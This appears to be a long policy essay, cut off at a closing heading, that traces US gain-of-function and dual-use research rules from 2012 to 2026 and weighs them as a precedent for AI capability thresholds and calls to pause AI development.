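# Gain-of-function and dual-use research oversight as a precedent for AI capability thresholds

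## Background: risky pathogen research and AI capability thresholds

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In the policy debate, the term refers more narrowly to work that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter. Since 2012, the US government has written a series of rules to specify in advance which of these experiments need special review before receiving federal funding and which should receive none. AI developers and regulators are now similarly trying to specify in advance which model capabilities should lead to extra safeguards, a restricted release or a halt. These markers are usually called capability thresholds. People who want limits on AI often cite the pathogen rules as a precedent, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

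### The research and its two dangers

The debate's other main term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board introduced the category in 2007. It covers legitimate life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. The board used the words "of concern" to single out a small set of experiments and leave the rest of biology alone. An experiment can easily be both DURC and gain-of-function, because DURC is defined by what others could do with the results and gain-of-function by what the organism can now do.

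Influenza research provides the standard explanation for why scientists would make a dangerous virus more dangerous. In the early 2000s, the bird flu virus H5N1 killed more than 60% of the people it was known to infect, but it spread poorly from person to person. Scientists feared that it might evolve to spread well and stay as deadly. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories looked for genetic markers of spread between mammals so that health authorities could watch for them in the wild. This was mainstream science, as US funding for influenza research through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007, and both projects fitted the World Health Organization's research agenda, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

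Risky pathogen research carries two dangers, accident and misuse. Biosafety covers the practices and containment that keep a pathogen from infecting staff or escaping by mistake. Biosecurity covers protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release, and it applies to information as well as organisms. The two dangers need different remedies. Better containment doesn't prevent misuse of a published paper, which might be enough to cause harm without a leak, and laboratory accidents can still happen if the paper is redacted. The National Academies trace a shift in the main worry about gain-of-function work from misuse to accidents, particularly after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. Rules written for one danger were therefore later applied to the other.

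### The H5N1 studies of 2011

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 virus that could spread among ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US government had funded both. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

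Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, and the editors of both journals asked the NSABB for a security review. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that nobody had previously withheld the results of a publicly funded project, after submission, because of dual-use risk. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only if parts of the methods were removed. Researchers with a legitimate need would get the full text another way.

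That plan failed partly for legal reasons. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, told the board on the advice of counsel that it had no authority to redact manuscripts. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify it where national security requires control. There was no lawful option between the two for a paper that was unclassified but worrying. In March 2012, after receiving more information about the research, the board voted to recommend publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other. The next month, a new charter removed the board's power to review specific experiments.

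No one responsible for security looked at the work until the viruses existed and the papers were written. The later rules mostly apply earlier, when the government can influence research by deciding whether to fund it.

On January 20, 2012, while the argument over publication went on, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it covered any research leading to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the live viruses that already spread among ferrets. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea, which CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* links to the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, wrote that this moratorium, from 1974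 to 1976, was the only other such pause in US biomedical research.

The moratorium on H5N1 transmission research was meant to last sixty days but lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had reviewed the safety and security conditions and that others nearly had. The reviews disagreed on containment. Fouchier and colleagues reported that Dutch advisers still thought an enhanced level-3 animal laboratory adequate, while Canada's public health agency wanted level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. In January 2013 the original signatories and one more declared the moratorium over. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and their co-signatories argued that the benefits of the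 work outweighed the risks because nature might produce such a virus anyway.

The episode is real but modest evidence that scientists can stop. The pause covered one line of work on one virus, and the people who declared it also decided when its conditions had been met.

### The US rules in order

The first federal rule arrived in the same month as the board's second vote.

- March 2012: the government issued its first DURC policy, for seven types of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins.
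- February 2013: the health department began special reviews of funding requests for gain-of-function work on H5N1.
- 2014: a companion DURC policy gave federally funded research institutions oversight duties of their own.
- October 2014: the White House paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- January 2017: the White House science office recommended review before funding for work with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens made more transmissible or virulent that could spread widely among humans and cause serious disease.
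- December 2017: the health department adopted its own procedure for that review, the P3CO Framework, and the funding pause ended.
- 2024: the government combined the DURC and enhanced-pathogen rules in a single policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025.
- May 5, 2025: President Trump signed an executive order against federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.
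- July 20, 2026: the science office approved the replacement, which bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, a category that the policy defines by seven outcomes and a test of societal harm.

The dates for 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The last entry is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the administration made public on July 28. Departments have 180 days from its approval, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. All these rules work mainly through federal funding. Stopping such research by every US entity would require further legislation, according to a footnote in the 2026 policy.

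### What a capability threshold is

None of these pathogen rules governs AI models, so anyone who applies them to AI is arguing by analogy. The 2026 policy does apply when someone proposes to make a computer-designed dangerous agent in a laboratory. Its prohibition does not cover purely computational research, including building models and software, unless the research involves a foreign entity of concern.

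AI capability thresholds developed separately, mainly in company documents. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

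*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, discusses capability thresholds alongside compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of processing power used in training. It is fairly easy to measure and available early, but it is a rough proxy, since more computing does not always mean more danger. A risk threshold is a numerical likelihood or severity of harm. This is what people care about, but nobody yet knows how to estimate it reliably. A capability threshold falls between the two. It describes something a model can do, or help a person do, that testers can at least try to check.

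A red line is a threshold that developers must not cross at all, whereas most thresholds in company frameworks require more safeguards once they are reached. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, strengthened its protections, and then judged them sufficient for release. If Critical had been a red line, OpenAI could not have released Astra even with stronger protections.

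Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from July 8, 2026, is a current example of a policy with a capability threshold for biology. The threshold covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models at this level, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters on what the model will discuss, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, continual testing for ways around them, and security controls. In a separate column, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its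 own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this division between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

This threshold measures uplift, the added ability a person gains from a model compared with the other resources available. Developers have chosen different baselines for this comparison. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021. They used a fixed year because, if the baseline moved forward with the technology, each new model might look like a small step even as the absolute danger grew. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks use the terms "significant", "meaningful" or "material" for the size of the uplift, and developers must use their own judgement about what these mean. Officials applying the 2026 pathogen policy have a similar task, because an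 experiment counts as DGOF research only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences".

### Three uses of the precedent

The simplest use of the pathogen research precedent is to show that people can stop dangerous work. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a temporary halt to the development of language models more powerful than GPT-4. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, placed that call in a line of earlier appeals over new technologies and compared it with the genetic engineering moratorium of the 1970s, though they wrote that research and ambitious innovation would go on. The main examples from pathogen research are the H5N1 moratorium and the funding pause of 2014. How much they show depends on what work stopped, for how long, and who could restart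 it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis used biology as a source of definitions, rewording the NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiments for language models. This use depends on the categories identifying the right work and still making sense when applied to software, but not on the biological rules ever having stopped anything.

The precedent is also a warning. Some of the harshest criticism of the old rules comes from the government that replaced them. A White House fact sheet of May 2025, quoted in AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025), said that policies over decades had "lacked adequate enforcement, transparency, and top-down oversight". The health department's preparedness office, in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the earlier policies "complex and subjective".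 These criticisms need checking against the record, because an administration promoting its own replacement has reason to be hard on what came before. The replacement has had problems too. It came more than ten months after the deadline in the president's order. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing that date. When the text appeared, even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

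Those critics were discussing pathogens, and it is other people who apply their complaints to AI. The complaints matter more for some uses of the precedent than for others. Anyone who borrows the seven categories has to address the charge that they are vague, because the wording is what they are borrowing. Someone who cites the moratorium only to show that scientists once paused their work can accept the whole complaint without weakening their argument.

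## How the US rules drew their lines, 2012 to 2026

Each US rule has a trigger, someone who decides whether a project meets it, and a consequence for the projects that do. Some triggers are lists of agents or experiments. Others are defined by outcome and cover any work that experts expect to produce a certain result, whatever the agent or method. Federal policy has moved from lists towards outcomes since 2012. The move began well before 2026, and the outcomes themselves have barely changed.

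### The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014

The first DURC policy, of March 2012, applied only to projects that combined one of its 15 agents and toxins with one of its seven kinds of experiment. It did not cover an Ebola project that involved none of the seven experiments, or any of those experiments on a virus that was not among the 15. *Regulatory Background*, a University of North Texas guide for its researchers, likewise states that the agents and experiments define the covered research "when combined".

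The DURC list of agents, which the National Academies give in full, includes the Ebola and Marburg viruses, both smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, highly pathogenic avian influenza and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. It also includes the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, which mainly threaten livestock. It omits the SARS virus, although SARS had caused an international outbreak in 2003, and the MERS virus, which scientists identified only later in 2012. The 2014 funding pause covered SARS and MERS work that the DURC list did not.

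The seven kinds of experiment are really seven effects. An experiment counted if it would do any of the following:

- make the agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupt immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
- make the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
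- change its host range (the species it can infect) or its tropism (the tissues or cells it infects);
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreate an extinct or eradicated agent from the list of 15.

The wording Georgia Tech gives its researchers includes the exception for justified work on immunity. None of the seven outcomes specifies a technique. The 2012 policy was therefore a hybrid, covering research only if it involved an agent on a fixed list and could produce one of those outcomes.

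If a project matched both lists, a reviewer then decided whether it met the definition of DURC. Anyone could check a project against the lists, but the reviewer had to judge what a hostile reader might do with a finding.

Under the 2012 policy, that judgement belonged mainly to federal agencies, which had to review the research they funded or carried out. The researcher first assessed the risk and, where necessary, worked out a plan with the funder to reduce it. The companion policy, released on September 24, 2014, and in force a year later, moved much of the work to universities and other research institutions. Each had to set up an institutional review entity, a committee that reviewed the relevant projects, wrote the risk mitigation plans, checked that researchers followed them and reported to the funder. The health department, HHS, justified the change by saying that institutions know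 best what goes on in their own laboratories.

Research found to be DURC usually went ahead under a plan, which could restrict where and how the researchers communicated their results or ask them to redact some details voluntarily. In extreme cases the agency could refuse funding, end it, or make classification a condition of the grant. According to the National Academies, the policies were meant to ensure oversight of such research, not to prohibit it or its publication. A White House official told their committee in June 2017 that no department had reported using voluntary redaction in a plan for any project reported under the 2012 policy.

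The 2012 policy was also openly provisional. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) gives the reviews two purposes, to mitigate risks "where appropriate" and to collect information for an updated policy.

### The P3CO Framework of 2017

The P3CO Framework replaced the special reviews of H5N1 proposals that HHS had run since 2013, and extended such reviews to any pathogen. Under the H5N1 criteria, researchers were expected to share their findings widely to benefit global health, and the funding arrangement had to let officials oversee both the research and how it was communicated.

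The framework defines potential pandemic pathogens by their traits, not by a list of agents. To qualify, an agent must be likely both to spread uncontrollably among humans and to make them seriously ill, so a deadly virus that hardly spreads does not count.

The framework covers proposals that are "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen of this kind, according to ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*. It excludes naturally occurring pathogens, whether still circulating or recovered from nature, however great their pandemic potential. It also excludes surveillance and the development and production of vaccines, even when the vaccine work changes a pathogen's properties. A laboratory could therefore study a lethal virus from a bat cave without a P3CO review, but would need one if its own work was likely to make a virus comparably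 dangerous.

Under the "reasonably anticipated" standard, someone has to predict from a written proposal what an experiment will produce, and that prediction determines whether anyone outside the funding agency reviews the proposal. The DURC list of agents had spared reviewers part of that task, because they could check whether a virus was on it.

The review ran in four steps.

1. The proposal went through ordinary scientific peer review.
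2. The funding agency within HHS, such as the NIH, decided whether the proposal met the definition. If so, it referred the proposal to the department.
3. A departmental group with expertise in science, safety, security, ethics and law reviewed the proposal and made a recommendation. It could find the work acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable with changes to the experiments or extra safeguards.
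4. The funding agency made the final decision.

The departmental group saw only the proposals that the funding agency sent, so the agency's forecast at the second step controlled everything after it.

For a recommendation in favour of funding, the reviewers had to be satisfied on eight points:

- independent experts had found the research scientifically sound;
- the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
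- the potential benefits to society justified the risks;
- no equally effective method could answer the question with less risk;
- the researchers and their institution could do the work safely and securely, and respond quickly to accidents and breaches;
- the researchers would communicate the results responsibly;
- the funding arrangement allowed continuing oversight;
- the work was ethically justifiable.

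The requirement that the pathogen be a credible pandemic source makes danger a condition of approval. The reasoning is presumably that nobody should create a pandemic virus to study a threat that nature is unlikely to produce. The criteria as a whole are based on the view that some enhancement work deserves public money, so under P3CO a team could openly propose to make a virus more transmissible in humans and still receive a grant.

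The framework bound only HHS, although the White House guidance it was based on was meant for every agency funding such work. That guidance also suggested using the communication limits in the 2012 DURC policy.

### The 2024 policy and the order of May 2025

By 2024 a researcher might have had to check one project against two DURC policies and the P3CO Framework, each with its own trigger. The May 2024 policy combined the three and sorted research into two categories.

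Category 1 succeeded DURC. It still required both a listed agent and a listed effect, but the list of agents was much longer. It drew on the pathogens and toxins whose possession federal law controls (the "select agents") and on the higher tiers of standard biosafety classifications. The policy listed nine effects instead of seven, and a reviewer still had to judge whether others could misapply the results. The institution and the funding agency handled these projects between them.

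Category 2, which succeeded P3CO, had no fixed list. It covered work reasonably anticipated to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential and to threaten public health, the health system or national security. The relevant effects were greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or the recreation of an extinct pandemic pathogen. These projects needed a departmental review before funding, in addition to checks by the institution and the agency.

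The 2024 policy also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. The definition did not require them to be confident that the outcome would happen, and it excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely.

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 called for a replacement for this policy the day before it was due to take effect. The order required agencies to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready. It also ended federal funding for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern and in other countries without adequate oversight. It defined the research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that enhances its ability to cause disease or makes it more transmissible. It then added seven outcomes, which closely matched the seven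 DURC effects, and a condition that the work could have significant societal consequences.

Agencies had to act on this definition quickly. In a June 18 notice, the NIH gave grant holders until June 30 to review their own projects, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that the order's definitions superseded its implementation of the 2024 policy and that it would not accept applications due after June 20 for such research.

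The suspension was clearer than the rules for research outside it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in July 2025 that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. For fourteen months, the suspension took the place of a review system. If an agency identified a project as dangerous gain-of-function research, the researchers had no equivalent of the P3CO criteria under which to argue for restoring its funding.

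### The policy of July 2026

The seven outcomes in the U.S. government's 2026 replacement policy follow the seven dual-use research of concern (DURC) effects of 2012 almost word for word. A footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror images of natural molecules, as an increase in harm. The new policy drops the old exception for clinically or agriculturally justified work on immunity. Instead, another footnote requires that any benefit for developing medical countermeasures be weighed against the possible harm.

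The range of agents covered changed most. The 2026 policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin, or any component of one, that can cause disease or other harm in humans, animals, plants or other living things. It also covers agents that can spoil food, water or equipment. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the policy, as issued, covers all biological agents used in life sciences research.

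The policy describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, similarly told members of FASEB, a federation of biology societies, that the earlier frameworks were built around a limited list of pathogens. That fits the DURC policies and Category 1 of the 2024 policy, but not P3CO, which had worked without a list since 2017. In 2026 the government applied the DURC outcomes, which are much broader than the P3CO ones, to every agent.

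Those outcomes alone would cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology, so the policy adds a test of "significant negative societal consequences". It defines these as a substantially negative effect on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or another critical system. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects in several sectors can add up to a significant one. The harm may also come from an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself, so the same definition now covers both escape and the older concern about misuse.

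The policy then divides work that meets the test of harm by likelihood. Research is DGOF if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, and the government will not fund it. Research is *potential* DGOF if it could result in one of them, and the government may fund it after an independent review. The policy does not define "substantial risk", but it defines "has the potential" using the 2024 test for "reasonably anticipated", which is a non-trivial likelihood in the eyes of experts. The likelihood that triggered review under the 2024 test still does, but some higher, undefined likelihood now triggers a ban.

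Before applying, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must determine whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. A designated official certifies the application for the institution. If the work is potential DGOF, the investigator and a review committee of at least five people with relevant expertise do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks every attestation and can reclassify a project that the applicants considered harmless. If the agency is considering funding a potential DGOF project, it requests a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan and sends them to a single government-wide review body.

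This independent third-party review body is to include officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to cybersecurity and law enforcement. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Officials can request a review within 30 days for work that responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security, provided that the potential benefits exceed the risks. The text does not call this faster review an exemption from the ban.

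The P3CO reviewers could recommend a project that would make a more dangerous pathogen if the benefits justified the risk and no safer method would work. The new body must instead establish that a project will *not* be DGOF research, and the mitigation plan must include changes to the experiments that keep it from becoming DGOF research. Under its definition, the plan cannot be used to allow potential DGOF research, which is hard to reconcile with a funding table that permits such research after review. Agencies will presumably have to resolve this in their guidance.

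In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director said the policy explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research "for the first time". The 2025 order had only suspended such work, and each refusal under the DURC policies or P3CO applied to a single project.

The policy requires investigators to evaluate their research continuously after it is funded. If an unreviewed project turns out to be potential DGOF, they should halt it, analyse the risk and inform the agency. If any project may have become DGOF, they must stop immediately and notify both the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The policy enforces these duties through audits and penalties, including loss of federal funding for up to five years.

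The policy also covers privately funded research at institutions that take federal money for life sciences. These institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research against the definitions and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work each year, but the policy does not forbid such work when it is privately funded. Under a separate category, international research of concern, the policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern or with foreign institutions and individuals of concern, whatever the experiment. For other foreign research that could reasonably pose a threat, agencies must assess the risk and the quality of local oversight.

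### What agencies had issued by December 2026

Much of this system depends on documents and bodies that agencies had to create after July 20. The review body was due within 90 days, by October 18. Guidance from funding agencies to research institutions was due within 120 days, by November 17. Departments' own guidance is due by January 16, 2027, which is also the deadline for institutions to put their committees and designated officials in place.

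The NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research, published a notice on July 28 but left the details for later. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects identified in 2025 as potentially dangerous remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. The pause ends only when departments have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. NIH's page for researchers, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, included the same conditions in September.

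On November 24, a week after the 120-day deadline, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on the watchlist in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. The list included NIH notices from November 13 and 16, so the school was following the agency closely. The National Science Foundation's draft grant rules replace "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, but the draft was open for comment until November 27 and the existing rules remained in force.

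Neither the NIH nor the White House appears to have announced the review body by early December. It may already exist, since agencies can appoint members before they publish a charter, though that would make little difference to a researcher with a paused project. The government has defined a class of permissible research and the review it must pass, but there is still no sign that anyone can apply for that review.

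### One proposal under every rule

Suppose a university team asks the NIH to fund a study of what confines an animal virus to its usual hosts. The virus appears on no federal list, and the 2014 funding pause would not have covered it because it is not an influenza, SARS or MERS virus. The work might produce a version that can infect another species, though that is not the aim.

| Rule | Does it apply? | On whose judgement | What follows |
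|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | No. A changed host range is one of the seven effects, but the virus is not one of the 15 agents. | The funding agency, using the list | Ordinary grant review |
| 2014 DURC policy | No, because it uses the same two lists. | The researcher and the institution, using the list | Ordinary grant review |
| 2017 P3CO Framework | Only if the likely result is a virus that spreads widely among humans and makes them seriously ill. | The NIH decides whether to refer the proposal; a departmental group reviews it | Funding, refusal, or funding with changes |
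| 2024 policy, overtaken before its start date | Not under Category 1, which needs a listed agent. Possibly under Category 2, if the likely result is an enhanced pandemic pathogen. | The researcher and institution, then the agency and department | Departmental review, if Category 2 applies |
| Executive Order 14292 (2025) | Possibly. A changed host range is a named outcome, but the order covers work that seeks or achieves it. | The researcher's own review, then the NIH | Suspension, if it applies |
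| 2026 policy | Yes, if the change has a non-trivial likelihood and could do significant harm to society. | The researcher, the institution and the NIH, then the independent body | Review, or a ban if there is a substantial risk of the change |

The DURC policies make it easiest to determine whether they apply. The decision requires no scientific expertise, and it doesn't depend on how much harm a virus could cause.

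P3CO does not apply if the virus might move into cattle, however much damage a cattle epidemic would do. If it might move into people, the NIH has to predict whether the resulting virus would also spread widely and cause severe disease. A virus that gains the ability to infect human cells does not necessarily spread from person to person. An official could therefore reasonably conclude that there was no reason to anticipate a virus with all these traits, and the proposal would then get only ordinary review.

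The cattle version does come under the 2026 policy, because agriculture and trade count towards societal harm. The human version may come under it on weaker evidence than P3CO required. The changed host range satisfies the list of outcomes, and the reviewers need only decide that it *could* have significant consequences, even if they don't expect a pandemic.

The next step depends on how likely the change in host range is. If specialists think it technically possible but highly unlikely, the investigator can attest that the work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, and the proposal proceeds as usual unless the NIH disagrees. If they see a real but modest chance, the proposal goes to the independent body, and the team has to show how it will alter the study to prevent the change. If the chance amounts to a "substantial risk", the NIH cannot fund the project. The NIH also cannot fund it if the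 team rewrites the proposal to make the change its goal, because the research then "seeks" that outcome, regardless of the odds of success.

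## The view that the 2014 funding pause shows dangerous work can be stopped

The best-known statement of this view is two sentences and a footnote in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. They wrote that "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society" and that it could do so again. The footnote lists the examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changing genes that children inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics.

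The footnote doesn't say when or where the gain-of-function pause took place. The obvious candidates are the voluntary H5N1 moratorium of 2012 and the US funding pause of 2014 to 2017. The funding pause fits better because a government imposed it and its purpose was much the same as that of the pause the signatories wanted. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, as US officials and their advisers had used the funding pause to write a policy. The signatories were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

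Society had hit pause, as the letter said, but by March 2023 the funding pause had been over for more than five years, and the US government could again fund such experiments if its reviewers approved.

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, made the general case at greater length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She was answering people who regard technological progress as inevitable. Grace listed valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning, which hardly anyone pursues in any country. The list also includes the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s and the guidelines that followed it, which prohibited certain experiments. Gain-of-function research is not on the list. The nearest entry is biological weapons, and Grace allows that those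 may simply not be useful. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on the 2014 pause, and someone who finds the pause a poor example can still accept it.

A narrower version of the view is that governments could copy the pause. If the US government could stop funding risky virology while it worked out the rules, it could also stop funding AI research it considers dangerous. But private companies do most of the leading AI research in the United States, and they don't rely on federal grants.

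### What the pause stopped

Two accidents at government laboratories, one with anthrax and one with avian flu, came a few months before the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause did not match the accidents very closely, since it never covered anthrax. On October 17, 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would stop new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. Officials chose these viruses because they spread through the respiratory system and could cause a pandemic. The accidents had made officials less willing to assume that even good laboratories would contain such a virus.

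The scope was broad in one way, since it included every influenza virus and not only the most dangerous strains. In other ways it was narrow. In a list of frequently asked questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that the pause did not apply to:

- testing naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous;
- work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus capable of replicating;
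- computer modelling, unless it accompanied covered work on real viruses;
- flu surveillance in general.

The pause also applied differently to different researchers. Government contractors had to stop ongoing covered work. Scientists with existing grants and those with no federal money were only asked to stop voluntarily. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out both new and continuation funding for covered work, so a grant holder who declined would presumably have run out of money at the next instalment. The NIH still accepted applications for these experiments and told peer reviewers not to mark them down. Its staff would then see whether the applicant could do something else instead.

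The pause involved few projects. The NIH initially identified 18 grants and contracts that might include covered experiments and wrote to the scientists in charge. The Congressional Research Service compared those 18, which were at 14 or more institutions, with 1,008 grants from the NIH's infectious disease institute in fiscal 2013. That is under 2%, although the comparison is rough because some of the 18 were contracts.

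The effect on the people who received the letters was immediate. KBIA (2014) reported that, at a meeting of the government's biosecurity advisers five days after the announcement, the virologist Kanta Subbarao said the moratorium would stop work towards a small animal model for MERS during an outbreak of the disease. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, said her order to stop work covered surveillance of circulating flu viruses. According to the November explanation, most surveillance should continue, so the NIH had either included too much at first or been unclear.

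This part of the record supports the people who cite the pause. A government decided that a kind of research was too risky to continue without better rules, and within days it ordered scientists to stop, without waiting for a perfect definition. Grace argues, about regulation generally, that officials need much less understanding to slow a field down than to speed it up, and the first weeks of the pause are a fair illustration. They also illustrate the drawback, which is that people who don't fully understand a field will stop some of the wrong things.

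The pause then became looser. The head of a funding agency could exempt work after determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. By the end, NIH director Francis Collins put the number of paused studies at 21, three more than the initial count, and said ten of them had eventually received funding through exemptions. At most eleven studies therefore went without federal money for the whole pause, and some of those researchers may have switched to experiments the pause didn't cover.

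Officials exempted almost half the studies, which is hard to reconcile with a test as strict as "urgently necessary". The initial pause may have covered a lot of work that should have continued, as Schultz-Cherry's complaint suggests, or officials may have applied the test generously once the scientists they funded began to ask for exemptions. The totals are consistent with either explanation, but not with a three-year halt to a whole field.

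### How it ended

The government planned to spend six months on deliberation and three more on writing and approving a policy, and it aimed to finish within a year, but the process took 38 months. During that time, the biosecurity board and the National Academies held consultations, and a contractor did a large study of the risks and benefits. The pause continued after the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted it on December 19 of that year, the day the P3CO Framework came out (NIH, 2017).

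The delay is some evidence in the pause's favour, because officials had tied its end to the adoption of a policy rather than to a date, and the restriction stayed in place when the policy was late. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was to last at least six months, but the letter contained no such condition for ending it. If the laboratories had stopped for six months and failed to agree on any protocols, they could have started again and still done what the signatories asked.

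Nobody involved in lifting the funding pause presented the new policy as a decision against the research. Collins told reporters that it was "just a way of regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change, since the NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Fouchier, whose ferret experiments had started the controversy, was pleased and hoped to resubmit proposals on H5 and H7 bird flu. The government had approved those proposals before the pause and then put them on hold, so for Fouchier, at least, the pause had been a long delay.

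Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and prominent critic of the experiments, called the new review "a small step forward" but thought it should reject such work altogether. He also wanted the moratorium to continue and to cover privately funded experiments, which the government had only asked scientists to stop voluntarily. So by the end of 2017, the people most worried about this research did not think anyone had stopped it. Writers on AI who cite the pause as a success are using a lower standard than Lipsitch's, which is that the work halted for a while and restarted under a formal review. That outcome still has some value, and it is close to what the 2023 letter requested.

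### The objection that governments could not even ban this

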